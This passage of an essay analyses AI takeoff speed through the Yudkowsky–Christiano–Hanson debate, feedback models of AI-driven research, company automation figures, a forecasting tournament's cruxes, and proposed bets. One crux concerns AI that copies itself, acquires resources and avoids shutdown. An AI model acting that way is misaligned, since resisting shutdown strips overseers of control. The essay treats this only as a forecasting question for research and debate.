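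Yudkowsky's own comparison with a nuclear pile suggests that people might detect a threshold before reaching it. While the multiplication factor $k$ is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, but a single neutron from an outside source still produces

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons in total. That is 2 when $k$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they added layers to their pile, and used the counts to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. The pile had a sharp threshold, and the physicists knew where it was before they got there.

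The same sum applies to AI if each 1% improvement made by people helps AI contribute a further $k$% through research, then $k^2$%, and so on. At $k=0.5$, AI would double the effect of human research, and at $k=0.9$ it would multiply that effect by ten. A laboratory that measured this multiplier over time could see it rise.

There would be no such warning if a single discovery took $k$ from 0.3 to 1.2, because at 0.3 the multiplier is only 1.4, which is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example suggests a jump like this. Christiano expected $k$ to climb gradually, because an AI that could improve itself much faster than people could improve it would have taken over that work from them earlier. He granted that AI could in principle go quickly from much slower than people to much faster, but he wanted Yudkowsky to describe a model in which it did.

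The sceptical argument therefore applies only to a threshold that AI reaches in a sudden jump. People can observe whether AI's contribution to research is rising, but if it has stayed low, they can't rule out that a single discovery will raise it the next year.

They also can't rely on a graph of AI's abilities to tell them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical version of the nuclear comparison. His reproduction number for AI research is

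$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma},$$

where $a$ is how strongly better AI could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify over successive generations of AI if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and fade if it is below.

In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money and researchers speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$, so rapid progress doesn't show that AI is amplifying itself. Amplification can also start unnoticed, because each improvement has to go into a new system before it can help produce the next. If that takes half a year, as Burtsev assumes, and $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2, a small head start needs at least 1.9 years to double, however much research people do. At $\mathcal{R}=3$ it could double in about four months.

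Burtsev also simulated several worlds that start with equally capable AI and differ only in the strength of the feedback. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence took about 53 years with his weakest feedback and less than six months with his strongest. He chose these strengths to produce different behaviour and did not estimate them from data, so the simulations are not evidence about which world is ours. They do show why anyone trying to find out should measure the feedback as well as the speed of progress.

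### What the two camps should expect to see

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagreed about several parts of this mechanism that people can measure now. None of them gave figures for the years before takeoff, but their arguments imply roughly the following:

| What to measure | Before a gradual takeoff | Before a local hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Climbs through moderate values for years | Stays modest, then jumps |
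| Where improvements come from | Many small advances and growing investment | A few insights that account for most of the gain |
| How far the leader is ahead | A few months, with the lead often changing hands | Further and further, as its AI does more of its research |
| How well improvements spread | Rivals soon benefit from one another's advances | Most of the gain stays with the project that made it |

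A takeoff can be hard without being local, so evidence about how far ahead the leader is tests only part of Yudkowsky's view. A long lead could also come from heavy spending rather than self-improving AI.

### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

The most direct attempt to measure the feedback is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Most of them are economists, and the lead author works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In the version they apply to data, the condition is

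$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first term is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, so it measures what research yields. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first term is about 1. Judging from past models, the third term is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

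For the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Between February 2025, when they take the benefit to have been about zero, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx0.09,$$

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. A staff survey is weak evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Making engineers more productive also speeds up research by less than the same amount, since research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

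The conclusion depends heavily on which estimates go into it. The paper lists published estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold, and a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Keeping its other assumptions gives these results:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
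| 1.5-fold (small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

| Reported productivity with AI | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |

AI has already passed the threshold if the highest estimate in each table is right, but not if the METR survey is right, whichever estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

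An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point. Someone would have to measure the feedback repeatedly to tell whether it is climbing or has jumped.

These figures seem to support Christiano's view a little, since AI companies now depend on the mediocre help with research that he expected to come first. But Yudkowsky never ruled out a period of useful AI assistants, and it is too early to say how long this one will last.

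### Automation and the pace of progress

AI's share of research work can grow much faster than research speeds up. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure is also self-reported, and it measures how much OpenAI uses these models, not how much they help.

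Outsiders can check the result against Epoch AI's index. Epoch found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its figures show a rise of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. So the trend sped up once, as Yudkowsky thought trends might, and then became steady again.

Ordinary growth is enough to explain a pace like this. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, developers use four to five times as much computing power to train models each year, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply the effective computing power by 12 to 15, which should add

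$$6.5\times\ln 12\approx16\quad\text{to}\quad6.5\times\ln 15\approx18$$

points a year. The check is partly circular, since the 6.5 comes from the same index, and AI may already have contributed to the improvement in algorithms. Still, the actual rise was slightly smaller than this, so there is no sign of a large extra push from AI. Any effect of the automation that Anthropic reported for the summer of 2026 might not have shown up yet.

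A future rise in the pace of progress could also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of the training process more than others, which would produce temporary spurts. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one almost free, the total cost nearly halves, then stops falling until someone improves the other step. For a year or so, the drop in cost might look like the start of a takeoff.

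They also think AI may accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, without speeding up the rest of the economy. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that output figures might give little warning. It also means a rapid rise in coding benchmark scores needn't lead to the broad abilities that his hard takeoff requires.

### Insights and rivals

Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter most has some support. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the large gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to one change, the replacement of an older kind of network by the transformer. But they also found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so its benefits arrived over years, as developers built bigger models. That gradual arrival is closer to what Hanson and Christiano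 expected.

It also makes a takeoff on fixed hardware less likely. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. An AI in that world could discover much better algorithms and gain nothing until someone built more data centres. If most future insights are like the transformer, an AI project that suddenly became much better at research would still depend on the chip industry.

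The evidence on how far ahead the top companies are is less systematic. The close finish at the 2025 Olympiad is weak evidence against a long lead, but it was only one contest, and companies can have better models they don't announce.

How well improvements spread affects the speed of a takeoff as well as its locality. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined rate is 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of laboratories went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories took 6.1. The parameters are again invented, but the result resembles Hanson's picture of a fast takeoff that no single project controls. Evidence that AI companies share most of their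 gains would therefore count against a local takeoff, and perhaps in favor of a fast one.

### A longer search for questions

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of a day looking for short-term disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute later organised a two-month search for them, after its 2022 tournament found specialists much more worried about AI than superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Critics suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with one another's arguments.

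The institute therefore recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. The two groups worked together in April and May 2023, and the institute announced the findings in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full account in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Rosenberg's journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

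Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They read, argued online and met in pairs, with each person summarising the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and several of its members attributed their changes to things unrelated to the project, such as governments' response to GPT-4.

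The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible *cruxes*, events whose outcome would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. They chose 33 for quick forecasts and studied a few at greater length. Almost all of these would resolve by 2030. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would reduce, on average, the disagreement about catastrophe between a typical pair of one worried participant and one sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

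On some questions the groups' forecasts differed widely, but the answers would hardly change what either group believed about catastrophe. On one that the organisers labelled "AI writes AI", the worried group's median forecast was 10% and the sceptics' was 2%. If the event happened, the likelihood ratio would be 5 to 1 in favour of the worried group's forecast. But the worried group would raise its median forecast of catastrophe only to 30%, and the sceptics would raise theirs only to 0.21%.

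Economic growth was an even worse short-term crux. The worried group put the chance that the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 10%, but learning the answer would not have changed the view of the median member of either group. Participants pointed out that 4% was not unusual historically and that growth might have little to do with AI. A question about growth above 15% in a single year was much more informative to the worried group, but it doesn't resolve until 2070.

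Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why the cruxes explained so little. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. The project may also have missed the best questions. Finally, someone who thinks catastrophe is 0.1% likely can't consistently expect to change their mind much, because they can give at most a 10% chance to later thinking it is 1% likely.

The answers also varied with how the organisers asked. They asked the question about self-copying AI twice, with slightly different wording. The worried group's median was 40% when participants had about ten minutes and 25% when they had about an hour. Using the quick answer would have given a likelihood ratio of 40 to 1 instead of 25 to 1.

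For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would change their opinions, and for the worried group, whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of the danger. Relying on such judgments is reasonable, since experts may know things that a single benchmark can't show, but it leaves open what evidence should persuade the experts.

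The project was about catastrophe, which can follow a gradual or a sudden takeoff, so it is only indirect evidence about the debate over speed. But much of the disagreement seems to have been about speed. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

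Researchers in other fields have met similar difficulties. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. In consciousness research, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that an experiment may end up testing something peripheral if every theory has to predict its result. The Olympiad bet had this problem, since both men could forecast a mathematics contest without using their theories of takeoff.

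### Three tests with dates

A better test would measure the feedback itself or its immediate effects. The following three bets could settle before a takeoff is complete. Their probabilities are invented for illustration, and real bettors would have to write down their own before seeing each other's.

**The pace of progress in 2028.** The bettors would compare the best score on Epoch's index at the end of 2027 with the best at the end of 2028. At the recent pace it would rise by about 14 points. A gradualist should expect a fair chance of a moderate acceleration, perhaps to twice that pace. Someone who expects a hard takeoff should think the pace more likely to stay ordinary or to jump:

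| Rise during 2028 | Gradualist's probability | Hard-takeoff probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 50% | 70% | 1.4 to 1 for hard takeoff (0.5 bits) |
| 20 to 40 points | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 for gradual takeoff (2 bits) |
| Over 40 points | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for hard takeoff (1 bit) |

If the gradualist's probabilities are correct, he can expect to lead by

$$0.4\times2-0.5\times0.49-0.1\times1\approx0.46\text{ bits},$$

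and if the other side's are correct, it can expect to lead by about 0.34 bits. That is around ten times what the Olympiad bet offered, because here each side expects something the other thinks unlikely. Either side can also win without the world ending.

Forecasters have already given probabilities for something like the bottom row. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. It is harder to say what a gradualist should predict for 2028. In 2021 Christiano said that if advanced AI came within ten years, he would expect a much faster takeoff than he otherwise would, perhaps lasting about a year. On that view he might put more than 10% on the bottom row, which would make the test worse at distinguishing the two sides. The bettors would also need to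 agree on what happens if Epoch changes the index or if its benchmarks become too easy to measure further progress in AI.

A bet could test whether the feedback from better AI to faster research climbs gradually or jumps. Every six months from 2027 to 2030, several AI companies would randomly assign some research teams their newest model and others its predecessor. An independent group would measure how much more research, in percent, the teams with the newest model completed for each extra point on the index. The gradualists would win if this figure spent at least a year between 10% and 15% before passing 15%, and the hard-takeoff side would win if it passed 15% without doing so. If it never passed 15%, neither side would win.

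This test comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. Existing estimates of the feedback are below 10%, so neither side has already won. The test would also be the hardest to run, because companies would have to reveal how useful their best models are and the teams would have to work long enough to produce measurable research. Passing 15% should still leave time to settle the bet if AI takes months to turn research into better models, but a jump far beyond 15% might not.

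The hard-takeoff side would win this bet if, at both the middle and the end of 2029, the same developer's best model was at least 14 points ahead of every rival's, which is about a year's progress at the recent pace. Otherwise the gradualists would win. Auditors would need to test unreleased models too, or a company could hide its lead. Such a lead would count against Hanson and Christiano even if AI progress remained smooth. It would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky if the leader had not spent much more than its rivals, because spending would then be a less likely explanation.
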